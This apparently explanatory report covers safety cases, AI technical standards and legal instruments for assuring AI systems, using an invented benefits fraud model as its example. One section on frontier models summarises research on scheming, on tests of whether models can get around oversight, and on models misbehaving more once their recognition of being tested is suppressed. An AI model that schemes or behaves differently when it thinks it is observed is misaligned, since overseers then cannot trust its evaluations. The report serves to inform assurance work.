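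NHTSA's *ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2024) proposed a voluntary program known as AV STEP. Applicants would have needed an independent assessment of their safety processes, including any safety cases, and of whether they followed industry standards. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in a notice dated June 26, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The agency cited its reevaluation of the proposal, public comments and progress on other initiatives. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes exemptions whose operating terms can change as a system develops, and reports that the agency has begun work on performance requirements for automated driving.

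### UL 4600

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for safety cases for autonomous products, first published in 2020 and written mainly for self-driving vehicles. It requires the developer to build a safety case and lists many topics to consider, such as sensor failures, maintenance, software updates and the behavior of other road users. The developer can omit some topics but must explain many of these omissions. UL 4600 doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe road tests, as a conventional test standard might by requiring a car to stop for a dummy pedestrian at a given speed.

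The standard also calls for an independent assessment and for measurements that show whether the claims still hold once the product is in use. For example, if a developer argues that its car detects nearly all cyclists, the developer should track how often the car misses cyclists on the road and revise the case if it misses too many.

A list of tests is easier to enforce because two inspectors should reach the same result. But a manufacturer can pass every test and still overlook a hazard that isn't on the list. UL 4600 makes that less likely, although two competent assessors might disagree about whether an argument is good enough. Conforming to UL 4600 doesn't prove that a vehicle has any particular crash rate. The standard isn't intended for systems like the fraud model, but the invented agency could write its own list of topics in the same way, starting with past appeals and complaints.

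### Safety cases for frontier models

Developers and researchers have adapted safety cases to frontier models. The main claim is usually that releasing a model won't lead to a catastrophe. They can support it by arguing that the model can't cause one, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the model isn't disposed to cause it.

A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a particular harm by testing it for the abilities that harm would require. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025) for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. They used five tests of whether a model could get around oversight and eleven of whether it could reason about itself and its situation. None of the tested models showed concerning levels of either ability, and the researchers argued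 that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming.

This is a strong argument if the tests cover the necessary abilities and the model performs to its full ability. It is also temporary, because results for models available in early 2025 are weak evidence about their successors. Balesni and colleagues conceded in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) that developers had not yet confidently met many of the assumptions behind such arguments.

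Once a model may be capable of serious harm, the developer has to rely more on safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer and colleagues, 2025) presents one possible approach, in which a hypothetical developer pays experts to try to defeat its safeguards, measures how much effort this takes, and uses the results to estimate how many would-be attackers would give up. The developer can update the estimate as people find new ways around the safeguards. But the estimate also depends on assumptions about how many people would attempt misuse and how persistent they would be, and these are much harder to test than the safeguards.

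In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections meant to keep it from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but it could no longer rule this out. The protections were narrow, so an assurance case based on them would not support a general claim that the model was safe.

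The hardest claim to support is that a model has no disposition to cause harm. In its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic examined whether its models might take harmful actions on their own initiative that later contributed to a catastrophe. One of its arguments was that Claude Opus 4 was unlikely to have consistent dangerous goals, and it concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, agreed with the conclusion but disagreed with parts of the argument. The example is useful to officials because they can see which parts of the reasoning a qualified critic disputed.

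Much of the evidence about a model's dispositions comes from behavioral tests, which the model may recognize as tests. Interpretability can help check whether this recognition affects its behavior. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes suppressing internal patterns linked to recognizing a test, after which the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This result undercuts any argument that infers good behavior in use directly from good behavior in tests.

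Interpretability evidence is currently more useful for challenging an assurance case than for supporting one. It can reveal a specific problem, but the tools miss too much to show that a model has no hidden motives. A developer can include a search that finds no hidden motives in its evidence, but the case shouldn't depend on it.

### Paperwork and confirmation bias

A safety case can also create false confidence. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft a few years earlier. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the British lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE had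 left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who have to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She thinks engineers should instead start by trying to show how the system could be unsafe. She also found little empirical evidence that safety cases work better than other methods.

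In the invented fraud case, for example, someone who wanted to launch the model could truthfully write "no wrong flags in the vulnerable group" and leave out the sample size. A busy official might not ask for it.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, easier to understand and written closer to the people who operate the equipment. He proposed calling them "risk cases". He also wanted more independent scrutiny, which should help with confirmation bias if the reviewers have enough time and the authority to delay a launch. But Nimrod had an outside adviser, the defense company QinetiQ, whose involvement did not prevent the failure.

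Assurance 2.0, a method developed by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes doubts part of the assurance case. People writing a case have to justify each step in the argument and look for reasons it might be wrong. They record the doubts they have answered, along with the answers, so a later reviewer can check them. They also list any remaining doubts and judge how much each one matters. The invented agency would write "only 50 claims tested" beside the claim about vulnerable people, where the official would see it before signing.

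This answers the objection about paperwork well but answers Leveson only partly, because a team can fill the record with doubts it knows it can answer. The agency should therefore have appeal staff, claimants' advocates and other outsiders contribute doubts and decide whether the team has resolved them. Leveson's complaint about the lack of evidence also remains. The Nimrod accident shows that a bad safety case can fail, and Haddon-Cave's judgment that a good one would have saved the aircraft is plausible, but neither shows how often safety cases prevent accidents.

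### Putting a number on confidence

Experts' confidence in each claim is not enough to determine how confident an official should be in the whole case. Suppose the agency fills the gap, and experts are then 95% confident in each of the four smaller claims. The chance that all four are true is about 81% (0.95⁴) if their possible errors are independent, 80% if the errors never overlap, and as high as 95% if the same mistake would make all four false. None of these results includes the chance that the agency forgot a fifth claim.

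More elaborate methods have similar problems. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017), by NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway, found that the techniques could produce implausible results. Supporters had usually offered an example in which the method gave a sensible answer, instead of testing whether its answers were reliable. The paper concluded that the techniques needed more validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

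Bloomfield and Rushby accept a role for probability only after reviewers have judged the argument sound. An official can follow this approach by asking for numbers where data support them and for written reasons elsewhere. For the invented model, "we tested 50 people from this group, and the true rate could be about 6%" is more useful to her than "we are 81% confident that the model is safe", because she can use it to decide what to test next.

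## Choosing a technical standard

The hypothetical benefits agency has so far written every requirement for its fraud model itself, from the 1% limit on wrong flags to the contents of the assurance case. Citing a published standard could save some of that work, since vendors may already follow it and auditors may already know how to check it. But standards with similar titles can contain very different requirements. If the agency wants its letters to claimants to be truthful but cites a standard on managing AI, it will probably get policies, role descriptions and meeting minutes instead.

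### Four kinds of standard

| Kind | What it settles | Example | What the invented agency would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | What words mean | ISO/IEC 22989, on AI concepts and terms | A contract in which both sides mean the same thing by "AI system" |
| Management process | How an organization runs its work | ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems | A vendor with policies, assigned roles and internal audits |
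| Method | How to do, measure or describe something | ISO/IEC TS 6254, on explainability | A list of explanation methods and a common way to describe them |
| Performance | What result a product must achieve | A maximum stopping distance for a car | A limit on wrong flags or untrue letters, if anyone had written such a standard |

Standards bodies write "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. A claim of conformity depends only on the "shall" statements, so an official short of time can learn a lot by reading just those. Even a "shall" statement may not set a limit on risk. NTIA's *Role of Standards* (2024), from the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, points out that a standard can explain how to measure a risk without setting the level at which it becomes unacceptable. Meeting such a standard doesn't show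 that the risk is acceptably low.

The label on an international document also indicates how it can be used. An International Standard has been through the full vote and often contains requirements. A Technical Specification (TS) covers a subject that is still developing. A Technical Report (TR) only provides information, so a vendor can't conform to one, even if it advertises "conformity".

### Who writes the standards

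The main international committee on AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), which ISO runs with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the body that covers electrical technology. SC 42's members are national standards bodies, each with one vote. INCITS/AI, a committee led by the private sector, represents the United States and is open to companies, universities and federal agencies. Drafts go through several rounds of comments and votes, and a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication.

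Volunteer working groups draft IEEE standards, which need at least 75% of the votes in the final ballot. UL Standards & Engagement, a nonprofit best known for electrical safety, publishes UL 4600 on safety cases. SAE International writes standards for cars and aircraft. RTCA writes them for aviation electronics, often with its European counterpart, EUROCAE.

Industry supplies much of the labor in all these bodies, and NTIA lists industry dominance among the main weaknesses of AI standards. The standards can also be hard to obtain. NTIA found that the ISO/IEC and IEEE standards cited in comments to the agency cost more than $1,700 in total, and that at least one draft on AI assurance was available only through ISO/IEC or a national member body. A group that represents benefit claimants is therefore less likely than a vendor to have read a standard, let alone influenced it. An official who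 cites a standard should at least restate its main demands in the requirement itself, where everyone can read them.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the vendor's own limits

ISO and IEC published the International Standard ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) adopts the text unchanged. SIST's Slovenian catalog entry, *Information technology* (2026), lists the same text as a European standard.

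An organization that conforms to the standard must have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. It must also assess how its systems could affect individuals and society, including through foreseeable misuse. An annex lists 38 controls, or specific safeguards. The closest to a testing requirement is control A.6.2.4, which requires the organization to define and document measures for verifying and validating a system, and to specify criteria for using them.

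However, the organization writes the criteria and decides which risks are acceptable. It can leave out a control if it justifies the omission in a document called a statement of applicability. Suppose the fraud model's vendor decides that wrongly flagging 10% of legitimate claims is acceptable, tests against that limit, records the results and investigates whenever the rate goes higher. The vendor could conform to every clause while its model sends 20,000 honest people a year to investigators. The 38 controls also don't require the vendor to explain individual decisions.

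The standard is still useful for what it covers. A vendor without a working management system may be unable to say which version of the model ran last March, and a serious impact assessment might identify the effect on flood victims before the first test does. An official who accepts a certificate should also ask for the vendor's risk criteria, its statement of applicability and the scope of its management system. The scope matters because the system may cover only one part of the company, and the fraud model may come from another.

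### Standards for explanation

ISO/IEC published *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Objectives and approaches for explainability* (TS 6254) in September 2025. SC 42 wrote it partly to help people comply with rules that use "explainability", "interpretability" or "transparency" for much the same thing, and the document uses "explainability" for all three. The definition is its most concrete guidance for officials. A system is explainable if it enables "a given human audience" to comprehend the reasons for its behavior. Meeting that definition requires naming the audience, so a vendor can't call the fraud model explainable to claimants just because its own engineers understand it.

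The rest is a guide to methods. TS 6254 classifies explanations by the reader's expertise and by their completeness, depth and form. It covers both models that people can read directly and tools that explain a model afterwards. The hypothetical agency could turn those categories into a questionnaire for vendors. But a vendor could answer every question, choose a recognized method and still send letters that give the wrong reasons, because the document sets no minimum standard for the resulting explanations. The contents of the final draft include an annex on concerns such as over-interpretation and "excessive persuasion", an effect that experiments with written explanations have found. The published text costs 204 Swiss francs.

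IEEE 7001, a full standard that IEEE approved in 2021, covers transparency in autonomous systems, including software that only gives advice. It sets levels from 0 to 5 for each of five audiences: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or other experts in a dispute. For users, level 1 calls for documentation of how the system works. Level 3 requires a function that, on request, briefly and immediately explains to the user what the system has just done. Level 4 also lets the user ask what the system would do in a given situation, which is close to a counterfactual.

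Separate levels for each audience would suit the invented agency, which could ask for level 3 or 4 for investigators and a different level for its auditor. The levels fit claimants less well, because claimants don't operate the model and the levels for the public deal largely with recognizing an autonomous system and knowing what data it collects. The levels also describe what kind of explanation people can get, and whoever specifies the system chooses the level. IEEE defines transparency as honest information about causes, which excludes deliberately false explanations, but an honest vendor could be mistaken about why its model flagged a claim and still meet level 4 if its wrong answers were fluent and immediate.

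### Functional safety and its narrow idea of harm

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a protective system working correctly, such as a sensor that stops a factory press when a hand gets too close. Its basic standard, IEC 61508, assumes that engineers write a specification and then build software to match it. A model that learns from data doesn't fit that assumption well, and some functional safety standards forbid AI.

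ISO and IEC addressed the problem in TR 5469, published in January 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical edition. TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. For Class II, they are only partly sufficient, but engineers can identify extra methods that reduce the risk enough. For Class III, nobody knew of suitable methods when the report was published. TR 5469 also grades how the AI is used, from making automated decisions inside a safety system (level A1) to having no effect on safety because engineers have isolated it (level D).

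As a Technical Report, it contains no requirements, but an official could turn one of its findings into a rule that allows Class III technology only at usage level D. A system that satisfied this rule could still be dangerous if its developer chose the wrong usage level. For instance, an AI tool that schedules a machine's work could double how often the emergency stop has to act, even though the tool may seem unrelated to safety. The report puts AI that changes the demand on a safety system in level C, where the rule would prohibit Class III technology.

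ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is of little use for the fraud model because it defines "harm" as physical injury, damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A family that misses its rent because the agency paused a payment has suffered none of these, at least not directly. An official who asked for a "functionally safe" fraud model would therefore be asking for protection against the wrong harms.

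ISO/IEC is developing a successor, TS 22440, that will contain actual requirements. The German standards body DIN lists Part 1, which covers requirements, as a project. The comment period on a committee draft of Part 3, which covers examples, closed on April 11, 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. It is too early to cite either part in a requirement.

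### How aviation traces software to its requirements

DO-178C, which RTCA published in 2011 for aviation, is probably the strictest software standard in wide use. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as one way to show that aircraft software meets the agency's regulations. Engineers first work out what would happen if a function failed. The worst effect determines the software's design assurance level, which sets how many objectives the developer has to meet.

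| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition, shown to change a decision by itself |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | 69 | Every decision, with each possible outcome |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Every statement in the code |
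| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount of the code |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

The levels require more careful work where a failure would do more harm. They don't represent measured failure rates, which testing can't establish for the most dangerous functions.

A rule from the invented scorecard illustrates the last column. It adds 30 points if the claimant has just moved *and* shares a bank account. At level C, one test claim with both signals is enough, because it makes the program run the line that adds the points. Level B also needs a claim for which the program doesn't add them, such as one with neither signal. If a programmer typed "or" instead of "and", both of those claims would still get the right score, and the mistake would go unnoticed. Level A needs three claims: one with both signals, one with only the move and one with only the shared account. With this mistake, the last two would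 each wrongly get 30 points, and the tester would find the error.

DO-178C also requires traceability. Developers turn each system requirement into detailed software requirements, link those to the code, and link tests to the requirements they check. For the scorecard rule, the chain might look like this:

1. System requirement: the scorecard gives extra weight to a recent move combined with a shared account.
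2. Detailed requirement: if the address changed in the past 30 days and another claimant uses the same account, add 30 points.
3. Code: the lines that compare the dates and accounts and add the points.
4. Tests: the three claims above, with the expected score for each.

Reviewers follow the chain down to look for requirements that nobody implemented or tested, and up to look for code that no requirement calls for, such as a forgotten line that adds points for one ZIP code. The upward check would be valuable in any system that makes decisions about people.

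Software can pass all of this and still cause a disaster if the requirement is wrong. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In each, flight control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading. The software largely did what its designers had specified, but the function they specified relied on a single sensor.

### Why learned models break the chain

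A neural network has no line of code for the 30 points. Training spreads whatever the model has learned about moves and shared accounts over thousands or millions of numbers that also affect every other claim, so the chain stops at step 2.

Test coverage also stops being informative, because the program that runs a network repeats the same multiplications and additions for every input. Processing a single claim may execute nearly every line of code, so a tester could report full coverage and still know almost nothing about how the model treats other claims.

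Industry and regulators agreed on this diagnosis some time ago. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* reviewed the existing aviation standards and explained why engineers can't reliably use them for AI. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, sums up the two main gaps. People can't directly understand the design of a complex learned model, and they can't trace its machine-produced low-level design to the function's requirements. DO-178C thus depends on a kind of explainability that conventional software has always had because people write it for other people to read.

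### Repairing the chain

SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write the missing standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. The draft introduces a unit called a machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. Engineers set requirements for the whole system and use them to guide the constituent's performance, data quality and development. DO-178C still covers the ordinary software around the constituent.

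In effect, the committee has replaced the link from requirement to code with links from requirement to data and to measured performance. A reviewer who can't find the line of code that recognizes a runway can still ask which runways and weather conditions the training data had to include, and how often the model is allowed to miss a runway.

Measured performance is weaker evidence because some failures are too rare to test for. The committee has therefore limited the first edition to models that learn from labeled examples before deployment and don't change afterwards, and to functions up to level C. Its stated reason is caution about a new technology, but the limits of testing also support the restriction. Aircraft designers usually aim to keep major failures below one per 100,000 flight hours, a rate that testing can demonstrate far more easily than the one-in-a-billion target for catastrophic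 failures.

The first edition also leaves out security and human factors, so a constituent could meet every objective even if the pilot misunderstands its output. Aviation standards bodies are developing assurance for learned models first and leaving explanations for users until later. An official who borrows from this standard would have to add requirements for those explanations.

The standard is late. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. The committee's EUROCAE web page, *WG-114*, now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of December 31, 2026, the same as for reports on human factors and security.

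The FAA set out its own plan in the July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. One of its seven guiding principles is to work within existing aviation processes, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. Another is to treat *learned* AI, which stays fixed after training, separately from *learning* AI, which keeps changing in service. Developers of learned AI have to consider the full range of conditions the product will meet over its life. Unmanned Airspace quotes the FAA's warning that the need to assure each update limits how often a developer can issue one. If the fraud model's vendor wanted to retrain it every month, the same rule would make the vendor slow down or pay for more testing.

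The roadmap sets a direction, but a manufacturer can't certify anything against it. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a 2026 report on three years of research, still finds uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) tries a different method for level A, where the new standard won't apply. It builds an argument from stated premises, much like an assurance case, about a system that lines an aircraft up with the runway. The system is a research example, so the paper shows what such an argument might look like but not whether a regulator would accept one.

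### NIST's zero drafts

NIST is trying to speed up the consensus process by writing the first draft itself. In March 2025 it announced a pilot project for "zero drafts", thorough proposals that a standards body can start from. According to NIST, people kept saying that AI standards need to arrive quickly and also need expertise from many people who don't usually take part in standards work, which are hard to achieve together. Anyone can comment on a zero draft by email, which is much easier than joining a committee.

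The pilot covers testing and documentation. The draft on testing is still an outline, while the one on documentation became a full draft in July 2026. That draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), provides templates for describing datasets and models to the public. *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026), from ANSI, the private institute that coordinates American standards, calls it the first document released in the pilot. Comments closed on September 16.

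NIST will revise the text and submit it to INCITS/AI. If INCITS/AI proposes it as a project and SC 42 accepts, the usual international process will begin, in which NIST expects to be "just one voice among many". The draft uses "shall" as standards do, to define what conformity means for those who choose to claim it. Amironesei and Dunietz stress that the word is not meant as regulation.

The draft's model template has eight main fields. It requires only the one that identifies the model and recommends one on governance. The other six are optional, including those on intended use, training and evaluation. The fraud model's vendor could therefore claim conformity by publishing a page with the model's name and version number, without reporting any test results. An accompanying default profile calls for more information, but organizations can replace it with another.

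Profiles are also the part most useful to an agency. Anyone can write one, and it can make optional fields mandatory but can't relax the template's requirements. The invented agency could write a profile for benefit fraud models that makes the evaluation, training and intended use fields mandatory, and require its vendor to follow it. If other agencies adopted the same profile, they could compare products on the same terms.

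The draft has another gap that is harder to close, since it covers datasets and models but not complete systems. It uses "model" to mean only the architecture and the learned numbers. For the invented agency, that leaves out the score at which a claim goes to an investigator, the pause in payments and the letters. The Center for Democracy & Technology objected that many of the most significant risks come from the way components interact, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. Its analysis cited several research frameworks for documenting systems as evidence of an emerging field.

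### Too slow or too early

Critics complain that consensus standards arrive after the technology has moved on. If NIST submits its documentation draft early in 2027 and SC 42 takes the usual three years, the standard will appear around 2030, five years after the project began. ARP6983 is in its eighth calendar year and still excludes most of what developers now build. Critics also make the opposite complaint, that a committee in a hurry will turn immature science into rules. If SC 42 had standardized one deletion test for explanations a few years ago, vendors would now be tuning their methods to a test whose ranking can change with the value that replaces a deleted input.

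NIST responds by standardizing only what is ready. Its *Extended Outline* (2025) leaves out system documentation because researchers had studied it less and organizations had less experience with it, and calls it a natural extension for later. This approach protects against premature rules, but the parts of a subject that are ready to standardize may not be the important ones. For example, a model's version number is easy to standardize, but claimants were not worried about it.

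Standards don't all have to mature at the same speed. Committees can settle vocabulary and record-keeping now, while tests for faithfulness stay in guidance that is easier to revise. NTIA says flexible standards last longer, provided that laws or regulations set the limits the standards leave open. For example, an agency can limit how many honest claimants it may wrongly flag without waiting for SC 42, and it wouldn't want a committee of vendors to set that limit.

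The harm from a late standard also depends on whether the system can be used before the standard is ready. An aircraft maker that has no accepted standard for a learned model must satisfy the FAA some other way before the aircraft can carry passengers, so delay mostly hurts the manufacturer. A benefits agency can launch a fraud model without any technical standard, and the delay then harms claimants. The case for borrowing an unfinished standard is therefore stronger for benefits agencies than for aviation.

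### Standards for the invented fraud model

The hypothetical agency could combine several documents, none of which binds its vendor until the contract makes it do so.

| What the agency wants | What to use | What the agency has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Shared terms | ISO/IEC 22989, and the definition of explainability in TS 6254 | The audiences: claimants, investigators, appeal reviewers and auditors |
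| A vendor that keeps records and corrects mistakes | ISO/IEC 42001 | The 1% limit, a list of controls the vendor can't omit, and a scope that includes this product |
| Explanations for investigators on request | IEEE 7001, user level 3 | A test of whether the explanations are true and help investigators |
| A public description of the model and its data | The July 2026 zero draft, cited by date as a draft | A profile that requires test results, and a description of everything around the model |
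| A reason for every part of the score | The idea of traceability from DO-178C, without citing the standard | A record linking each reason in a letter to a fact in the file and to the scoring rule |

The agency should probably leave out TR 5469 and ARP6983, because it controls no machinery and has no aircraft. Citing them might make the requirement look more rigorous, but it would give the vendor's lawyers grounds for dispute.

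The readable scorecard is also preferable because the agency can trace every point to a written rule, a line of code and a test, as the last row of the table shows. With a complex model, the agency can trace a reason in a letter to a fact in the file but not to a rule, so it has to measure whether that fact drove the score.

None of these standards specifies how to make that measurement or how often the reasons given to an individual must be the true ones. They cover who should get an explanation, what form it can take and who in the organization is responsible for it. They also set no limit on wrong flags, but officials should set that themselves. Testing whether reasons are true is a technical matter that a standards body could take on once researchers agree on a method. For now the agency has to write its own test into the requirement, such as the check on 500 letters, along with the share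 that must pass.

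## Writing the requirement into law, contracts or agreements

The hypothetical benefits agency's test on 500 letters binds nobody until the agency puts it into a contract, a regulation or another document with legal force. A contract would bind the vendor but give claimants no rights, while a regulation could give them rights but would be slower to change. The agency may have to justify writing its own test, because Congress decided in 1996 that agencies should normally use private standards where suitable ones exist.

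### The preference for consensus standards

Section 12(d) of the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, enacted in March 1996, requires federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless doing so would be "inconsistent with applicable law or otherwise impractical". The section appears in the US Code only as a note to section 272 of title 15. OMB's Circular A-119, *Federal Participation in the Development and Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards*, last revised in 2016, explains how agencies should apply the rule when they regulate, make purchases or run programs.

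A standards body qualifies if its process is open and balanced, gives participants due process and a way to appeal, and works by consensus, meaning general agreement but not necessarily unanimity. Balance means that no single interest dominates the decisions. An agency should also consider whether fees or other barriers kept public interest groups out. Balance and barriers to participation both matter for AI standards because industry does much of the work.

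"Impractical" includes cases where a standard would fail to meet the agency's needs, be ineffectual, or be less useful than another standard. The agency should consider how much protection the standard provides, whether technology has advanced since the committee wrote it, whether small companies can comply, and whether the agency could enforce it. The invented agency doesn't have to rely on ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, to limit wrong flags, because that standard lets vendors choose their own limits and so wouldn't meet the agency's needs.

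An agency that uses a government-unique standard in place of a consensus standard must send its reasons to OMB through NIST. The Commerce Department has summarized these reports every year since 1997, most recently in NIST's *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2025). No consensus standard tests whether letters give claimants the true reasons, so the invented agency can write its own test without a report. It would have to explain itself if it wrote its own rules for a vendor's management system instead of citing ISO/IEC 42001, but not if it cited the standard and added its own limits.

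### Comparing the instruments

| Instrument | Whom it binds | How fast it can change | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Anyone Congress names | Usually slowly, because it takes a new act of Congress | The penalties or right to sue that Congress provided |
| Regulation that incorporates a standard | People the agency has power to regulate, and the agency itself | Often a year or more, even to adopt a new edition | Orders, fines or the loss of a license, and courts can overturn agency decisions that break the rule |
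| Recognition of a standard | Nobody, unless a company chooses to rely on the standard | Months | The agency can reject a claim of conformity, and a false claim may be illegal |
| Guidance | Nobody | Weeks or months | Nothing, unless the conduct also breaks a statute or regulation |
| OMB memorandum | Federal agencies | Whenever OMB decides | Pressure from OMB or the president, but no right for the public to sue |
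| Procurement clause | The vendor, and any subcontractor whose contract repeats it | At once for new contracts, usually by agreement for existing ones | Suspension, withheld payment or termination |
| Voluntary agreement | The parties, often without legal force | Whenever the parties agree, or one leaves | Bad publicity, or possibly a consumer protection case if a company's public promise was deceptive |

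The faster instruments are also easier to undo. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew both of its circulars on explaining credit refusals on the same day, but it couldn't withdraw the statute behind them. The law review article *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025) calls OMB's memoranda "intermediate instruments", which turn broad principles into structures and procedures that agencies can act on. That makes them useful, but OMB replaced its March 2024 memorandum on agencies' use of AI a year after issuing it.

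Voluntary agreements suit matters on which the government can't issue orders or doesn't want to. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September 2026, is one example. A voluntary agreement would be a poor substitute for a contract with the fraud model's vendor, because the agency is the customer and can refuse to buy the model unless the contract includes the terms it needs.

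The invented agency would probably do best to use both a regulation and a contract. Its benefits regulation could use technology-neutral language to entitle claimants to the true principal reasons for a pause in payments. The contract could contain the test, the numbers and the vendor's duties. Courts generally require agencies to follow their own regulations, so a claimant given a false reason could rely on the regulation. The regulation might not take long to issue, because the Administrative Procedure Act exempts rules on benefits from its notice-and-comment requirements. However, an agency's own statute or policy may still impose them.

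### Turning a private standard into a regulation

An agency incorporates a standard by reference when it cites the standard in a regulation instead of reprinting it. The Freedom of Information Act, in section 552(a) of title 5, treats the cited text as if the government had published it in the Federal Register, provided that the text is "reasonably available" to the people it affects and the Director of the Federal Register approves. The Office of the Federal Register sets out the procedure in part 51 of title 1 of the Code of Federal Regulations:

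1. The agency chooses an eligible publication, such as a standard or specification, that the people affected can obtain and use.
2. In the proposed rule, it summarizes the standard and explains how people can read it while they prepare comments.
3. After considering the comments, it asks the Office for approval at least 20 working days before submitting the final rule, and sends a copy of the standard.
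4. The Office checks that the rule identifies the title, date, edition and publisher, and tells readers where to find the standard. It does not judge whether the standard is any good.
5. The agency publishes the final rule. From its effective date, the parts of the standard that the rule makes mandatory are law.

Approval covers only one edition of a standard. If a regulation incorporated ISO/IEC 42001:2023 and a new edition came out in 2028, the 2023 text would remain the law until the agency amended the rule. A vendor that switched to the new edition could break the law by dropping a control that only the 2023 edition contained.

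A regulation that incorporates a technical standard doesn't automatically adopt new editions, which is inconvenient but justified. If it did, a private committee could change federal law without public notice, and the vendors on the committee could relax their own obligations. An agency can reduce the delay by announcing in guidance that it won't act against anyone who follows a newer edition it considers at least as protective. It could also incorporate only the parts least likely to change, such as definitions.

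Material can be "reasonably available" without being free. The Office considered requiring free online access when it revised its rules in 2014, but decided against it. Publishers often provide a read-only version on their websites, and people can inspect incorporated material at the Office in Washington. That may be enough for a manufacturer with a compliance department, but it is much less useful to a volunteer who helps people appeal benefit decisions and wants to search the text and copy a paragraph into a letter.

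### Who may publish a standard that has become law

ASTM, a nonprofit that writes technical standards and sells them to fund its work, has twice gone to court over free copies of them. In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org*, ASTM and two other standards bodies sued Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit that posts legal materials online. The trial court ruled in 2022 that Public.Resource.Org could post 184 of the 217 disputed standards in full but not 32 others, which differed from the versions that agencies had incorporated. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the ruling in 2023. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc*, the appeals court held that copyright law's fair use exception protects non-commercial publication of incorporated standards.

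The next case involved UpCodes, a business whose website lets anyone with a free account read building codes and the standards they cite. It charges for extras such as bookmarks, notes and AI tools. In 2024, it posted ten ASTM standards cited in the 2018 International Building Code, which Philadelphia and other places have adopted as law. ASTM asked the trial court to order UpCodes to take them down while the case continued. The court refused, and on April 7, 2026, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit upheld that decision.

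The U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc’y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) summarizes how the court applied the four parts of the fair use test:

- Purpose: UpCodes copied the standards to tell people what the law is, while ASTM wrote them to improve industry practice. This favored UpCodes, even though it is a business.
- Nature of the work: technical standards are factual, and copyright protects them even less once they are part of the law. This strongly favored UpCodes.
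- Amount copied: UpCodes copied everything, but people have to read a whole standard to comply with it. This also favored UpCodes.
- Effect on the market: a free copy can replace a paid one, but nobody had shown how much of ASTM's revenue came from standards that had become law. The court found this factor "equivocal".

ASTM had updated nine of the ten standards since the 2018 code, but UpCodes still displayed the old versions because the law referred to them. An edition fixed in law can quickly become outdated. The updates also made the harm to ASTM harder to judge, since builders who want to follow current practice may still buy the new editions.

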